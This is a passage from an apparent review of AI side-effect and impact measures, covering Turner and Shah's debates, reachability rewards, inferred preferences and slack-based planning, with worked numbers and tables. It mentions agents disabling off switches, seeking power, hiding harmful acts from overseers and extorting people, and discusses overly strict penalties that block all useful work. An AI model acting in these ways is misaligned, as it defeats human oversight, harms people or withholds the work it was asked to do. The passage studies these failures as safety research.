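| 0.8 | 20% | −0.002 | 89% | 20% | 0.68 |
| 0.9 | 10% | −0.001 | 65% | 10% | 0.54 |
| 0.99 | 1% | −0.0001 | 9.6% | 1% | 0.08 |
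| 1 | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

At $x = 1$ the two filters behave identically. Both stop every harmful action, so a designer who tested them only at that setting could not tell which one was worth relaxing. They differ only at lower thresholds, where the designer can count how many useful actions each filter passes for every harmful one.

A filter that can partly tell useful actions from harmful ones may still not be accurate enough. However the designer sets $x$, the discriminating filter passes useful actions at less than ten times the rate of harmful ones. If a harmful action does 1,000 units of damage instead of 100, the filter would have to pass useful actions at about 10.1 times the rate of harmful ones to do more good than harm. It then has no useful setting either, though its accuracy hasn't changed. The more damage a single mistake can do, the more accurate a filter has to be before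 anyone can relax it.

Long tasks also require more accuracy. At $x = 0.9$, the discriminating filter passes 65% of useful actions. If it scores each action separately, a paperclip that takes five useful actions to make gets through only about 12% of the time, while a harmful plan that takes one action gets through 10% of the time. The filter loses most of its advantage because the useful task has more steps.

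### What the counterexample proves

Turner called the random filter a clear strawman and felt that they had both started trying to score points. ofer apologised and said the example was only meant to show which step of Turner's argument was unclear, and that the random filter and intent verification were not comparable in any way. ofer said that to defend intent verification, Turner would have to show that it could stop bad actions and still allow good ones, including at steps where no single action helps the goal much.

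Turner took ofer to be arguing that false positives made the central idea wrong and probably beyond repair. That would be a much stronger claim, and the random filter doesn't support it, because many good filters also block everything at their strictest setting.

A follow-up comment stated the point more exactly by calling ofer's argument an existence proof. If you know nothing else about an impact measure, it may block all harmful behaviour while "all of the difficulty" lies in making it lenient enough. The commenter accepted that people knew something about Turner's measure, but didn't think it was obvious that designers could relax it enough for useful work without also letting harmful behaviour through.

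This version of the argument seems right. A measure that blocks all harm only when it also blocks everything useful does no better than a random filter, so its strictness is no evidence of progress. Turner's reply needed a further premise, that the measure ranks most useful actions as safer than harmful ones. If that premise holds, relaxing the measure could be a matter of tuning, but otherwise the designers have yet to start on the difficult part, which is separating useful actions from harmful ones.

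The random filter doesn't show which kind of measure Turner's is. The paperclip example is more relevant to that question because intent verification gives a useful action and an unwanted one the same score there. The example shows a weakness in intent verification when an agent that could gain power works in small steps, but we can learn much less from it about attainable utility preservation without intent verification.

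### A penalty of 2 on every action

Rohin Shah, who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of AI safety research, made a similar argument about penalties. Suppose an agent can earn at most 1 and gets 0 for doing nothing. If every other course of action carries a penalty of 2, then anything else scores −1 or less, so the agent provably does nothing.

Shah used this to criticise the properties that Turner wanted an impact measure to have. The 2018 post lists sixteen, among them that the measure should use no information about human values, work in any environment, and let designers know in advance how much impact it allows. Turner argued that attainable utility preservation had all sixteen. Shah pointed out that a constant penalty meets every one except "natural kind", the requirement that the measure rest on a clear and universal concept. Some of the others are arguable, since a constant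 penalty doesn't grow with impact, but Shah counted them as met because an agent that never acts never chooses the greater impact. For anyone who wanted a penalty that varied, Shah suggested adding 2 to their preferred impact measure.

Turner replied that the list included "natural kind" for a reason. Shah answered that people could disagree about what is natural, and that "anything other than inaction is impactful" seemed a more natural idea than penalising an agent for gaining abilities as well as losing them. But nobody would dispute that a constant penalty is a bad impact measure, so Shah wanted the list to require that the AI be able to do things. Turner was already considering such a requirement.

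Adding a weight doesn't fix the constant penalty. In the earlier example, the useful plan has a reward of 0.6 and the harmful one has a reward of 1. With a weight of λ, they score 0.6 − 2λ and 1 − 2λ. The agent does nothing while λ is above 0.5 and chooses the harmful plan as soon as λ falls below it. It never chooses the useful plan, because the penalty is the same for both and the harmful plan earns more.

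Shah also saw specific reasons to think Turner's measure was too strict as written. Shah guessed that the rule against inflating the paperclip unit would block about half of all actions, which is a serious problem for an agent that works in many small steps. Turner called this "a great point". If each action independently had an even chance of being blocked, only one in 32 five-action plans would get through.

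Another worry was that almost anything an agent does may slightly change the chance that people switch it off. Being switched off affects the agent's ability to achieve every goal, so even a slight change in that chance counts as impact. Shah described a case where people are used to the paperclip signal and every other action makes them a little more likely to turn the agent off. The agent could then only send the signal. Turner agreed that this might be true, but did not yet know whether it would be too restrictive or would be beneficial by making the agent favour actions that people approve of.

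Turner admitted focusing on making sure the measure allowed nothing bad, and did not expect it to be too hard to loosen the measure while keeping it safe. Shah doubted this and suspected that no measure could be objective, safe and useful at once.

### At least one way to do every task

Turner's final reply to the existence-proof comment was that an agent under the measure "can seemingly do every task in at least one way", and that designers should then increase the number of ways until they matched people's intuitions, as a precaution. Elsewhere, Turner distinguished ruling out some methods of reaching a goal from ruling out the goal itself, and observed that nobody had yet named a goal that an agent under this measure could not pursue with low impact.

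If Turner is right, the measure is very different from a constant penalty, which leaves the agent no way to do anything. But the claim needs support. The lack of counterexamples was unlikely to convince Shah, who had usually looked for one and failed before raising an objection. Shah needed an argument that covered all possible cases. A task with one permitted method may still be out of reach in practice if that method is very slow or the agent cannot find it.

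Turner thought the critics had given up too early. One person had worked on the measure for two months, and Turner doubted having spent even five minutes thinking seriously about how to relax it. In another thread, Turner asked what data supported the claim that relaxing impact measures was hard. The other participant cited intuitions from studying mathematics and algorithms and thinking about impact measures, and admitted that this was not a rigorous argument. By the end, they nearly agreed that the problem looks hard but that nobody should dismiss it as impossible.

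The agent's clean record in the 2019 grid worlds is some of the missing evidence. Neither a random filter nor a constant penalty could reliably match it, so the measure must distinguish useful actions from harmful ones to some extent, at least in small worlds.

However, the formula that Turner and colleagues tested does not include intent verification. The grid worlds would have been an easy test of it, because the agent has nothing better to do there than walk to the goal. If the goal is five steps away and the discount is 0.996, the reward is worth about 0.984 after a step towards the goal and about 0.980 after waiting, so the step would pass. The problem ofer raised occurs only when a pure maximiser would abandon the task for something much more valuable, such as gaining power.

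In a later review of the 2018 post, Turner restated its main idea. Turner had come to see power-seeking as the worst part of an agent's pursuit of goals, and asked what would happen if an agent penalised itself for becoming more able to achieve its own goal. This is almost the reverse of intent verification, which requires each action to make the agent's goal more attainable. Together, the two rules would allow only actions with a small positive gain. In the paperclip example, they would permit the last bend and block the takeover without a separate impact penalty, but the agent still couldn't fetch the wire, because fetching it gains nothing.

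## Whether a measure can be objective, safe and useful at once

Shah's criticism of attainable utility preservation came from a broader conjecture that no impact measure can be objective, safe and useful at once. An objective measure doesn't depend on human values, a safe one rules out every catastrophic plan, and a useful one still lets the AI do useful things. In 2018, Shah believed the conjecture but admitted to having no proof, or even an argument strong enough that everyone should mostly believe it. A milder version from March 2019 appears in *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, a forum thread in which Turner collected critics' views. In that version, Shah calls the three properties hard to combine and expects usefulness to trade off strongly against the other two.

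Any two of the three properties are easy to get. A constant penalty on every action is objective and safe, a measure that scores every action as zero is objective and useful, and a perfect model of what people want would be safe and useful.

### The Go example

Shah began with the seemingly weak requirement that an impact measure should rule out every scenario in which people go extinct and still allow most of what people already use AI for. One of those uses was playing the board game Go, at which DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten a world champion in 2016.

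Suppose people had cared enormously about never being beaten at games. AlphaGo would then have been a catastrophe, even though the program and its physical effects would have been the same. A measure that doesn't depend on values must give AlphaGo the same score in that world as in ours, so it either permits a catastrophe in that world or forbids a harmless and useful program in ours.

Turner replied that AlphaGo arguably had a minuscule objective impact. Shah answered that this was the point, because it would mean a low-impact program had caused the catastrophe. Turner wanted a more realistic example of a terrible outcome with low objective impact, and had not yet seen one.

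Turner later replied more fully that a low-impact agent could win at Go and still leave people able to beat it, for example by switching it off. A single defeat is a catastrophe only for people whose goal is never to lose, and Turner thought human goals "are simply not of this form". Turner argued that real catastrophes destroy people's ability to get what they want, while people can recover from lesser harms.

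Wei Dai, who writes on AI safety, suggested that the goal of never causing an instance of extreme suffering, even in a computer simulation, does have this form. Turner conceded that attainable utility preservation does nothing about suffering inside the agent's own computations, but considered that a separate problem. Turner also doubted that the goal was absolute, since extreme suffering has already happened and people still care how much more there will be. Wei Dai then pointed out that an AI might inflict suffering to extort something from people, which could take less physical effort than its ordinary work.

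Shah agreed that the Go example was extreme and that people probably don't have such goals. The example still shows, more narrowly, that no value-blind measure can be both safe and useful under every possible set of values. Turner needs only a measure that works for the values people actually have, and assumes that under all of those values the worst outcomes are the ones that remove options. This is still an assumption about human values, but a much weaker one than a list of what people like.

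Shah also gave, with little confidence, an example closer to ordinary work, in which the agent must design a robot that cares for elderly people. Shah suspected that either the agent couldn't do this with low impact or the measure would also permit some catastrophic plan for some goal. Part of the worry was that a good enough design might help people build a dangerous AI.

### Why Turner wanted to leave values out

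Turner's first reason for wanting a value-agnostic measure was to prevent one mistake from defeating both the AI's goal and the safeguard. Designers need an impact measure mainly in case they fail to teach an AI what people value, and a measure that relies on the same teaching can fail with it.

The second reason was that a reliable measure of bad impact would be as hard to build as a fully aligned AI. Designers could reverse the measure's sign and tell an agent to maximise the result, and the agent would do what people wanted, so anyone able to build the measure would not need it as a safeguard. Turner's example of an acceptable measure was the share of states still within reach, as opposed to a neural network trained to score how much "bad change" has occurred.

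Turner's own measure may still respond to people's values, because it gives the agent a reason to avoid actions that people disapprove of and might respond to by switching it off. In Shah's imagined world, people who couldn't bear to lose at Go would presumably unplug AlphaGo, so the measure could score the same program differently there than in our world, even though nothing in its definition refers to Go.

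Shah liked this feature but thought it covered only some of what people want. If an asteroid were about to hit the Earth, the agent might know that people wanted it deflected and still be unable to deflect it with low impact. Shah also argued that the measure becomes less value-agnostic the more it relies on approval, and quoted Turner's own warning about basing a measure on value learning. Turner answered that the measure doesn't need value-learning input.

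Turner and Shah were using different tests of objectivity. Turner was asking what designers have to supply, and the designers supply nothing about values. Shah's conjecture is about what the scores depend on, and with approval they depend partly on what people want. So if approval is what makes the measure both safe and useful, the measure is no longer objective in Shah's sense and does not refute the conjecture. Shah said that if approval and intent verification had strong effects, attainable utility preservation would count as a form of value learning.

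Turner's strategic concern was reliance on a learned model of values, which approval at least avoids. But approval works only if people notice what the agent is doing, understand it and can switch the agent off. Turner thought the penalty would deter a harmful act unless the agent was extremely sure of keeping it secret. This is somewhat reassuring for an agent of modest ability, but less so for one that is good at hiding things.

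Turner later gave up the list of desired properties that had started the argument, and said that Shah's three were about right. Turner also suggested, with low confidence, that impact measures face a similar limit and can have only two of three properties: allowing large effects, needing no ready-made set of concepts for describing the world, and assuming little about values. If so, attainable utility preservation might allow small good effects without designers supplying the concepts or the values, but they would have to supply at least one of these for larger good effects.

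### When people need a large impact

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, doubted that the size of an impact was the right thing to measure. In a comment that Turner reproduced in *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*, Christiano expected AI to make the world change faster and become more complicated, until people had to rely on AI to achieve anything and could no longer choose the direction they were heading in. They would want AI systems to help them negotiate agreements, improve institutions and build safer AI, all of which would change the world a great deal. Christiano asked in what sense the terrible outcomes would have a higher objective impact than this intended work.

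If they don't, a designer who lowers the penalty may reach a harmful plan before a useful one.

Turner answered that low-impact agents could still slow things down. Each one could change the world only by a limited amount in any direction, and no single agent would surprise people with a sudden gain in ability. With a good measure, the combined impact of several agents would not exceed the sum of their budgets. Turner also hoped that limiting impact would let people build systems that only answer technical questions, and use the answers to solve the rest of the alignment problem.

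This is a reasonable plan for buying time, but parts of it had not yet been worked out. In Armstrong and Levinstein's example, two AIs deflect an asteroid together while each has almost no measured impact, so giving each AI a small impact budget doesn't automatically keep their combined impact small. Turner also granted that using the answers would not, at face value, be low-impact, and intended to explain later how to get around this.

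### Krakovna's weaker test

Krakovna largely agrees with Shah. In the 2019 thread, Krakovna worried most that a value-agnostic measure applied to the real world would mostly track things nobody cares about, such as heat and the positions of air molecules. Random auxiliary rewards, like those in Turner's grid worlds, would mostly reward particular arrangements of air. Much of this problem would go away if the agent could perceive only what people can, but then it might not notice poisonous gas in a room. Krakovna concluded that a measure might not be able to be both useful and "truly value-agnostic".

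On AXRP in 2021, Krakovna recalled Armstrong's example of an agent that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody minds if the water is ordinary, but it is a real loss if the water was special and its owner wanted to keep it. Only information about the owner's preferences distinguishes the two cases.

But Krakovna didn't think being value-agnostic mattered much in itself, and proposed asking whether designing the measure is easier than learning human values in general. Human preferences could enter through the features used to describe the world, or through the weights on different goals. The description should be as coarse as possible while still separating situations that people value differently. If people prefer green vases to red ones, the description has to include colour, but it can leave out the exact position of every molecule in the vase.

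Filan doubted in the thread that even this would save work. Turning on a computer that does anything important changes the weather, people's schedules and eventually which children are born, so a measure would need a description of the world very close to the one people use to judge it. Getting that description might take as much human input as learning values, and designers who had it could drop the impact measure. Filan called this more an impression than a belief. By 2021 Krakovna wasn't certain the measure would be easier to build, but thought a separate term for side effects might at least make the agent's reward easier for people to inspect.

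Wei Dai raised a different problem with setting a lower bar. A measure that prevents only catastrophes could leave an agent free to do lesser damage. People might accept such damage from an AI working to prevent human extinction, but not from one designing a better widget.

### Weighing the waste

Krakovna's test is easier to apply to particular proposals. The chemical plant described by Lindner and colleagues shows how much a little knowledge can help. A penalty on the mass of the plant's waste favoured 2 tonnes of poison over 6 tonnes of oxygen at every λ.

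Suppose the designers instead count each tonne of oxygen as a fraction $w$ of a tonne of poison. The outputs are still worth 10 for the poisonous reaction and 9 for the clean one, so their totals are $10 - 2\lambda$ and $9 - 6w\lambda$. The agent chooses the clean reaction when

$$\frac{1}{2-6w} < \lambda < \frac{3}{2w}$$

This range exists whenever $w$ is below 0.3. If the designers set $w$ at 0.1, any λ between about 0.71 and 15 works. They only need to know that oxygen is less than about a third as bad as the poison by weight, not exactly how bad the poison is.

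Suppose the designers wrongly list a toxic gas as harmless, and a third reaction, with an output worth 9.5, releases that gas. The penalty for this reaction is zero, so the agent runs it instead of the clean reaction, however high λ is set. Under the crude penalty on mass, a high enough λ would at least have shut the plant down. Letting values into a measure can therefore remove the one thing a strict setting had guaranteed, which is the kind of failure Turner wanted to avoid.

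Value-blind measures also suppress good side effects. Lindner and colleagues imagine that the plant's agent finds a way to capture carbon dioxide at no cost. It should do so, but a penalty on change encourages it not to. They describe a general family of deviation measures that could fix this:

$$d(s_t, s'_t) = \sum_x w_x\, f\big(V_x(s'_t) - V_x(s_t)\big)$$

Here $s_t$ is the actual state and $s'_t$ is the baseline. Each $V_x$ measures how good a state is for some purpose, $w_x$ is that purpose's weight, and $f$ determines how gains and losses count. In attainable utility preservation, $f$ is the absolute value, so capturing carbon adds to the agent's penalty if it changes any $V_x$. If $f$ counts only losses, improvements add no penalty. If $f$ keeps the sign, improvements reduce the penalty.

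But changing $f$ alone is risky. In Turner and colleagues' grid worlds, the agent whose penalty counted only losses disabled its off switch, because staying on was a gain. To allow carbon capture but still forbid disabling the off switch, designers have to choose functions $V_x$ that reflect what people want. Lindner and colleagues warn that designers can misspecify these functions just as they can misspecify the original reward, and consider how to choose them an open problem.

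### Keeping later tasks possible

Krakovna and colleagues took a different approach in 2020 by asking why side effects matter. They answered that people may want something else done in the same place afterwards. Breaking a vase matters because somebody may later want to put flowers in it, but it wouldn't matter if nobody would ever use the room again.

They therefore pay the agent extra for leaving possible later tasks achievable:

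$$r_{\text{aux}}(s_T) = \beta\, D(s_T) \sum_i F(i)\, \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_i(s_T)}\big]$$

Each later task $i$ is to reach a goal state, and $F(i)$ is the probability that it comes next. $N_i(s_T)$ is the number of steps needed to reach that goal from the current state $s_T$, and γ discounts distant goals, as in relative reachability. $D$ is 1 when the current task has ended and $1-\gamma$ before then. The weight β has the same role as λ, and a higher β makes the agent more careful.

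On its own, this reward encourages the agent to take sushi away from a diner, since later tasks might involve sushi. Krakovna and colleagues fix this by imagining a second agent that has done nothing since the start. When both agents attempt the later task, the first is rewarded only once both have reached the goal. This replaces $N_i(s_T)$ with the larger of the two agents' step counts. If the diner would have eaten the sushi anyway, the second agent never reaches a goal that needs it, and the first gains nothing by saving it. In deterministic environments, the method creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

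Krakovna and colleagues tested it in small grid worlds with eight values of β from 0.3 to 1,000, and kept the highest value at which the agent still earned its full task reward. The sushi column gives the average number of times per run that the agent interfered, and the other columns give the average number of side effects.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | One box | Two boxes and coins | Three boxes and coins |
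|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Later tasks, no second agent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Later tasks, with second agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| The same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The coin worlds are the best test of leniency. The agent must collect every coin, and collected coins vanish, so no agent can finish the task and then return the world to its starting state. An agent rewarded for reversibility has no reversibility reward left to lose once it takes a coin, so it jams the boxes against the walls to save time. The agent rewarded for later tasks collects all the coins and goes around the boxes. Estimating the later-task reward with a neural network made the method practical in the largest world, where it prevented about two thirds of the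 side effects. For that version, the researchers accepted any β that preserved at least 90% of the task reward.

The method uses no information about values, because $F$ gives every goal state the same probability. Its leniency may depend on the fact that these worlds contained little besides things a person might care about. Suppose a room contains a vase that can break and a paper clip that can fall down a drain. Either accident makes two of the room's four states unreachable, so if distance doesn't matter, each removes half of the possible later tasks and incurs the same penalty.

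Suppose the agent could gain 0.01 of reward by losing the clip on one errand, and the same amount by breaking the vase on another. If later tasks are equally likely to need either object, every β permits both accidents or prevents both. If the designers know that one later task in ten needs the vase and one in a thousand needs the clip, any β between 0.1 and 10 lets the agent lose the clip but protects the vase. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning $F$ from human feedback. This requires finding out what people are likely to want done next, which may be easier than finding out everything they value, although a rare task can still matter a great deal.

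### Reading preferences from a room

In the 2019 thread, Krakovna said that a measure that plausibly met the weaker test already existed. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to infer some of people's preferences without asking them. People have already arranged the room they live in to suit themselves by the time a robot arrives. If a fragile vase stands intact in a busy part of the room, they have probably been taking care not to break it.

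The robot imagines that a person, Alice, has been acting there for some time. It considers different rewards she might have been pursuing, each a weighted sum of features such as the number of broken vases. For each set of weights θ, it adds up the probabilities of all the past behaviour that could have produced the state it sees, $s_0$:

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{pasts ending in } s_0} p(\text{past} \mid \theta)$$

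The robot then adopts the weights that make the present state most probable, assuming that Alice usually, but not always, chose the actions that served her best.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that three of Alice's ten equally good routes run through the vase. If she didn't care about the vase, it would have a 0.7 probability of surviving one walk and about a 0.03 probability of surviving ten. If she did care, it would almost certainly survive all ten. An intact vase after ten walks is therefore evidence that she cares, since it is about 35 times as likely if she does as if she doesn't.

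The robot adds the inferred reward to its task reward. Shah and colleagues put the adjustable weight on the task reward, so a higher weight is more lenient. They tuned this weight separately for each method and compared the results in small grid worlds.

| Test | Task reward only | Penalty for departing from the starting state | Relative reachability | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
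| Vase on the robot's route | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Moving toy train on the route | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Picking apples without being told to | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Replacing a train's battery, with reward | Passes | Only if the penalty is light | Only if the penalty is light | Passes |
| Replacing a train's battery, without reward | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
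| Vase far from Alice's route | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |

In the battery tests, a toy train stops unless someone gives it a new battery, and batteries can't be reused. Both penalties treat taking a battery as a side effect. The robot that infers preferences starts with one of two batteries missing and the train still running, and infers that Alice wants the train to run and doesn't mind using batteries. It delivers the second battery even when its task reward is only for reaching a door. This is much more lenient than a lighter penalty could be, because the inferred preferences both allow a good side effect and give the robot a reason to produce it.

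In the last test, Alice never had a reason to go near the distant vase, so it would have survived whether or not she cared about it. The robot therefore infers almost no preference about the vase and walks through it, while both value-blind penalties protect it. Shah and colleagues note that this happens when the robot knows where Alice started. If it considers many possible starting points, some of her possible routes pass the vase, and the robot can infer something about her preferences from the vase's survival.

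The inference needs no feedback from Alice, but the robot must know how the room works and which features to consider. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that supplying those features adds to the designer's burden. The robot can also infer preferences Alice doesn't have. In the battery world, it inferred that she disliked batteries, since wanting to get rid of them would explain the missing battery almost as well as wanting the train to run.

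*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) removed the need for hand-written features. Its program learns features from practice data, then simulates backwards from the observed state to infer what must have happened. From one snapshot of a simulated cheetah balancing on a front leg, the program inferred how the cheetah got there and learned to imitate the movement. The experiments tested whether it could recover skills like this one, so the evidence about side effects still comes from the small grid worlds.

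The program has to learn its features separately because a single state contains too little information to determine both the features and their value. If it learned both from that state, it might rate the present state as good and every other state as worthless. That would be the strictest form of the starting-state baseline, in which any change counts as a loss.

Even with good features, an agent can infer the wrong preferences from the state of a room. Lindner, Shah and colleagues describe Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. The mess is weak evidence of how clean he would like the room to be, and a robot that took it as his preference would have no reason to tidy up. The researchers expect the method to reduce the human supervision an agent needs, but not to replace it.

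## Slack: fixing in advance how much of the task may be lost

Shah and colleagues' robot had to balance the preferences it inferred against its task, so someone still had to tune a weight between the two. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, replaced the weight with a ranking that puts the task first. The designer sets the slack, which is how far the agent's performance may fall below the best it could achieve. Within that limit, the agent reduces side effects as much as it can. They describe the full method in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (2022).

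They object to a penalty weight because it has to convert between different units, such as the minutes an agent spends pushing a box and the cost of cleaning a rug. A weight may also fail to guarantee how well the agent does its task. The agent's owner might accept some dirt on the rug if keeping it clean made the agent ten times slower, and a limit on lost time is easier to state than a weight.

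### The box and the rug

In their main example, an agent has to push a box across a room as quickly as possible. Its designers left the rug out of its model because the rug has nothing to do with the task, so the agent pushes the box straight over it and leaves it dirty. Once the agent knows about the rug, it solves

$$\min_{\pi} H(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_1^{*} - V_1^{\pi} \le \delta$$

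Here $V_1^{\pi}$ is the task reward the agent can expect from plan π, $V_1^{*}$ is the most it could expect from any plan, and δ is the slack. $H(\pi)$ is the total penalty for the plan's side effects.

Suppose the agent earns 30 for delivering the box, minus 1 for each minute it takes, and each square of rug it dirties adds 1 to $H$.

| Plan | Minutes | Task reward | Reward lost | Rug squares dirtied |
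|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across the rug | 10 | 20 | 0 | 4 |
| Across one corner | 12 | 18 | 2 | 3 |
| Around the rug | 16 | 14 | 6 | 0 |
| Leave the box | – | 0 | 20 | 0 |

With a slack below 2, the agent goes straight across. From 2 up to 6, it cuts across the corner, and at 6 or more it goes around. Even with a slack of 20, it doesn't leave the box, because it breaks ties in favour of the task.

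No penalty weight λ would make the agent cut across the corner, because that plan beats the straight one only if λ is above 2 and beats going around only if λ is below about 1.33. Slack can therefore select the kind of compromise that no weight could select in Ramirez and colleagues' example.

The corner plan also shows a drawback. With a slack of 2, the agent spends two extra minutes to save one square of rug. Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that their agent uses as much of the slack as it needs for any improvement, however small, and that people would often reject such a trade.

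### Calculating how much slack is enough

The agent can calculate the slack, so the designer doesn't have to guess it. The agent first finds its best plan for the task, then plans again without any action that has a side effect. The difference in reward between the two plans is the smallest slack that avoids all side effects, which is 20 − 14 = 6 in the example. If there is no second plan, side effects are unavoidable and the user has to choose a slack. The user can also choose a smaller slack if the calculated loss is too great.

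Armstrong and Levinstein worried that nobody would know even roughly what the right penalty weight was. This calculation gives the designer a definite number, in minutes, but only after the agent has learned which actions do damage.

How the planner enforces the limit also matters. Saisubramanian and colleagues build on a 2015 method by Kyle Wray, Zilberstein and Abdel-Illah Mouaddib, which checks each action separately. The agent may take action $a$ in state $s$ only if

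$$\max_{a'} Q_1(s,a') - Q_1(s,a) \le (1-\gamma)\,\delta$$

where $Q_1$ is the Q-value for the task and γ is the discount. Losses of this size at every step add up to at most δ after discounting, so the agent stays within its limit. But at a discount of 0.95, the value in their experiments, a single step may use only a twentieth of the slack. If one turning commits the agent to a detour that loses 6 after discounting, this rule requires a slack of 120. A planner that checked whole routes would need only 6.

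### Learning which effects are bad

The agent starts with no knowledge of its side effects. Saisubramanian and colleagues compared several ways for it to learn.

| Source | What the agent learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exact penalties for randomly chosen actions | How bad each action is | People can rarely give exact numbers |
| Strict approval | Which actions do any damage | Treats mild and severe damage alike |
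| Lenient approval | Which actions do severe damage | Misses mild damage |
| Corrections | A better action wherever a person steps in | Somebody has to watch all the time |
| Demonstrations | Where its own plan differs from a person's | Treats every difference as damage |
| Exploration | The penalty for each action it tries | Does real damage outside a simulator |

A learning algorithm then predicts the penalty for actions the agent has no feedback about. In the box world, it uses only whether the agent is pushing the box and what kind of surface it is on.

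They tested the method on 15-by-15 grids. In the box world, pushing the box over some surfaces brought a penalty of 5, and over others 10. In a driving world, going fast through a puddle splashed water and brought a penalty of 5, or 10 if a pedestrian was nearby. The car could always avoid the penalty by slowing down, which doubled the cost of a move from 1 to 2.

Corrections needed the least feedback to reduce side effects. Exact penalties and strict approval both worked well after about 500 answers. Demonstrations were less reliable because they contain no information about places the person never went.

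The researchers varied the slack from 40% to 100% of the calculated minimum. As the slack grew, side effects tended to fall, while the cost of the task changed little. The calculated slack was typically at most 15% of the task's cost, so they used 15% in box worlds where some damage was unavoidable. Feedback still reduced the damage. Strict approval worked less well, because the agent had to choose the lesser harm but couldn't tell mild damage from severe.

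They also tried a weighted penalty adapted from Krakovna and colleagues' work. It performed poorly when the agent had learned about side effects from feedback, though with perfect knowledge it sometimes came close to the best possible result. The slack agent did well with knowledge learned the same way, so slack may tolerate mistakes better. The comparison is rough, however, because the researchers had to alter the penalty to fit their setting and tried no weight above 0.9.

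Neither method can protect something the agent doesn't perceive. When the agent's description of the box world left out the type of surface, a push over the rug looked the same as a push over bare floor, and feedback worked less well.

Their alternative is for a person to change the room, for instance by putting a protective sheet over the rug. In another version of the box world, a simulated designer could choose from 24 such changes. After watching at most five runs, it found one that prevented the damage without any slack. In a driving world with potholes, avoiding all damage required a slack of 25%, because the car had to slow down or take a longer route. Changing the surroundings can remove the conflict between doing the task and avoiding side effects, but only where somebody has the authority and time to do it.

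### Usefulness is guaranteed and safety is not

If the agent's model of the task is right and it plans accurately, its expected task reward can't fall more than δ below the best possible, which a penalty weight doesn't guarantee. But the slack must be smaller than the whole value of the task, or the agent may not do the task at all. For example, if furniture blocks the way around the rug, an agent with a slack of 20 will leave the box where it is.

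The method guarantees no similar limit on harm. With a slack of 1, the agent in the example goes straight across the rug whether each square carries a penalty of 1 or a million. A weighted penalty would stop it once the penalty was large enough, but with slack, the severity of the harm affects only the choice among plans that meet the limit on task loss.

For this reason, Saisubramanian and colleagues restrict the method to side effects that are "undesirable, but not catastrophic". They also assume that the effects appear immediately, always follow from the same actions in the same states, and don't stop the agent from finishing its task. They say the ranking may have to change for safety-critical effects. An earlier planner by Shun Zhang and colleagues did the opposite, stopping work if it found side effects were unavoidable.

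Later experiments show that a limit on lost performance can rule out behaviour that reduces damage. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) lets an agent choose which kind of feedback to request, but returns to a weighted sum with no slack. Compared with an agent that ignored side effects, this agent did about 36% worse on a navigation task, 75% worse at crossing a room with vases and 16% worse at pushing a box. It reduced damage in all three tasks, but a slack of 15% would have excluded those results.

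*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) puts the task ahead of avoiding side effects. It deals with groups of robots that do damage only in combination, such as by carrying several large shelves into one narrow corridor. The method divides the blame among the robots, which then revise their plans. In a test with two real robots, the share of harmful states fell from 40% to 10%, though the layout made some harm inevitable. In simulation, some harm remained even when every robot revised its plan, because the robots still had to do their tasks optimally. *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024) instead allows cooperating agents some slack.

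A similar trade-off appears among language-model agents that do favours for one another. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), a penalty on favours that harm an absent team reduced the share of risky favours that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, but also reduced the share of favours granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. A designer could have approved that loss of 7 percentage points in advance as slack, but nearly a quarter of the risky favours would still have done harm. Automatic reports of the errors that earlier favours had caused seemed to help the agents keep helping in safer ways.

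### Ranking safety first

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) studies the reverse ranking. Its agent prefers whichever plan has the higher probability of avoiding an unacceptable outcome and considers task reward only to break ties, so no amount of reward can justify even a tiny extra risk.

This removes the guarantee of usefulness. If fetching a cup of tea has a 0.002% chance of causing an unacceptable accident and standing still has a 0.001% chance, the agent stands still, no matter how much anyone wants the tea. Shakerinava and colleagues say the ranking suits only goals that nobody would trade off against each other, which may be uncommon in practice. They suggest it for requirements such as keeping an AI system inside a sealed test environment.

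Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian (2025) change the ranking of objectives from place to place in *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences*. Their simulated underwater robot puts collecting samples first in open water and protecting coral first when it carries a sample near a reef. It makes a separate plan for each situation and then joins the plans.

Joining the plans can make the robot go in circles, with one plan sending it towards the reef and another sending it back. Without a correction, the robot reached its goal in 88% of underwater trials, and similar agents succeeded in 83% of trials in a warehouse and 95% in a taxi simulation. The correction keeps the plans for the most important situations and revises the others until every position has a route to the goal. It raised all three figures to 100%. When the agents had to infer from ten examples which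 ranking applied where, success fell to 97%, 96% and 63%. A designer who puts harm first only in certain places can therefore keep the agent useful if a workable route exists and the agent recognises those places.

### Protecting other agents' goals

*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) also requires the agent to complete its task, but it measures side effects by what other agents can no longer do. Attainable utility preservation tracks the agent's own loss of options, which can differ. For example, if a tall robot puts a tool on a high shelf, the robot can still reach it but shorter people can't.

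Their planner starts with a list of goals that others might pursue. Among plans that complete the task, it chooses the one with the lowest value of

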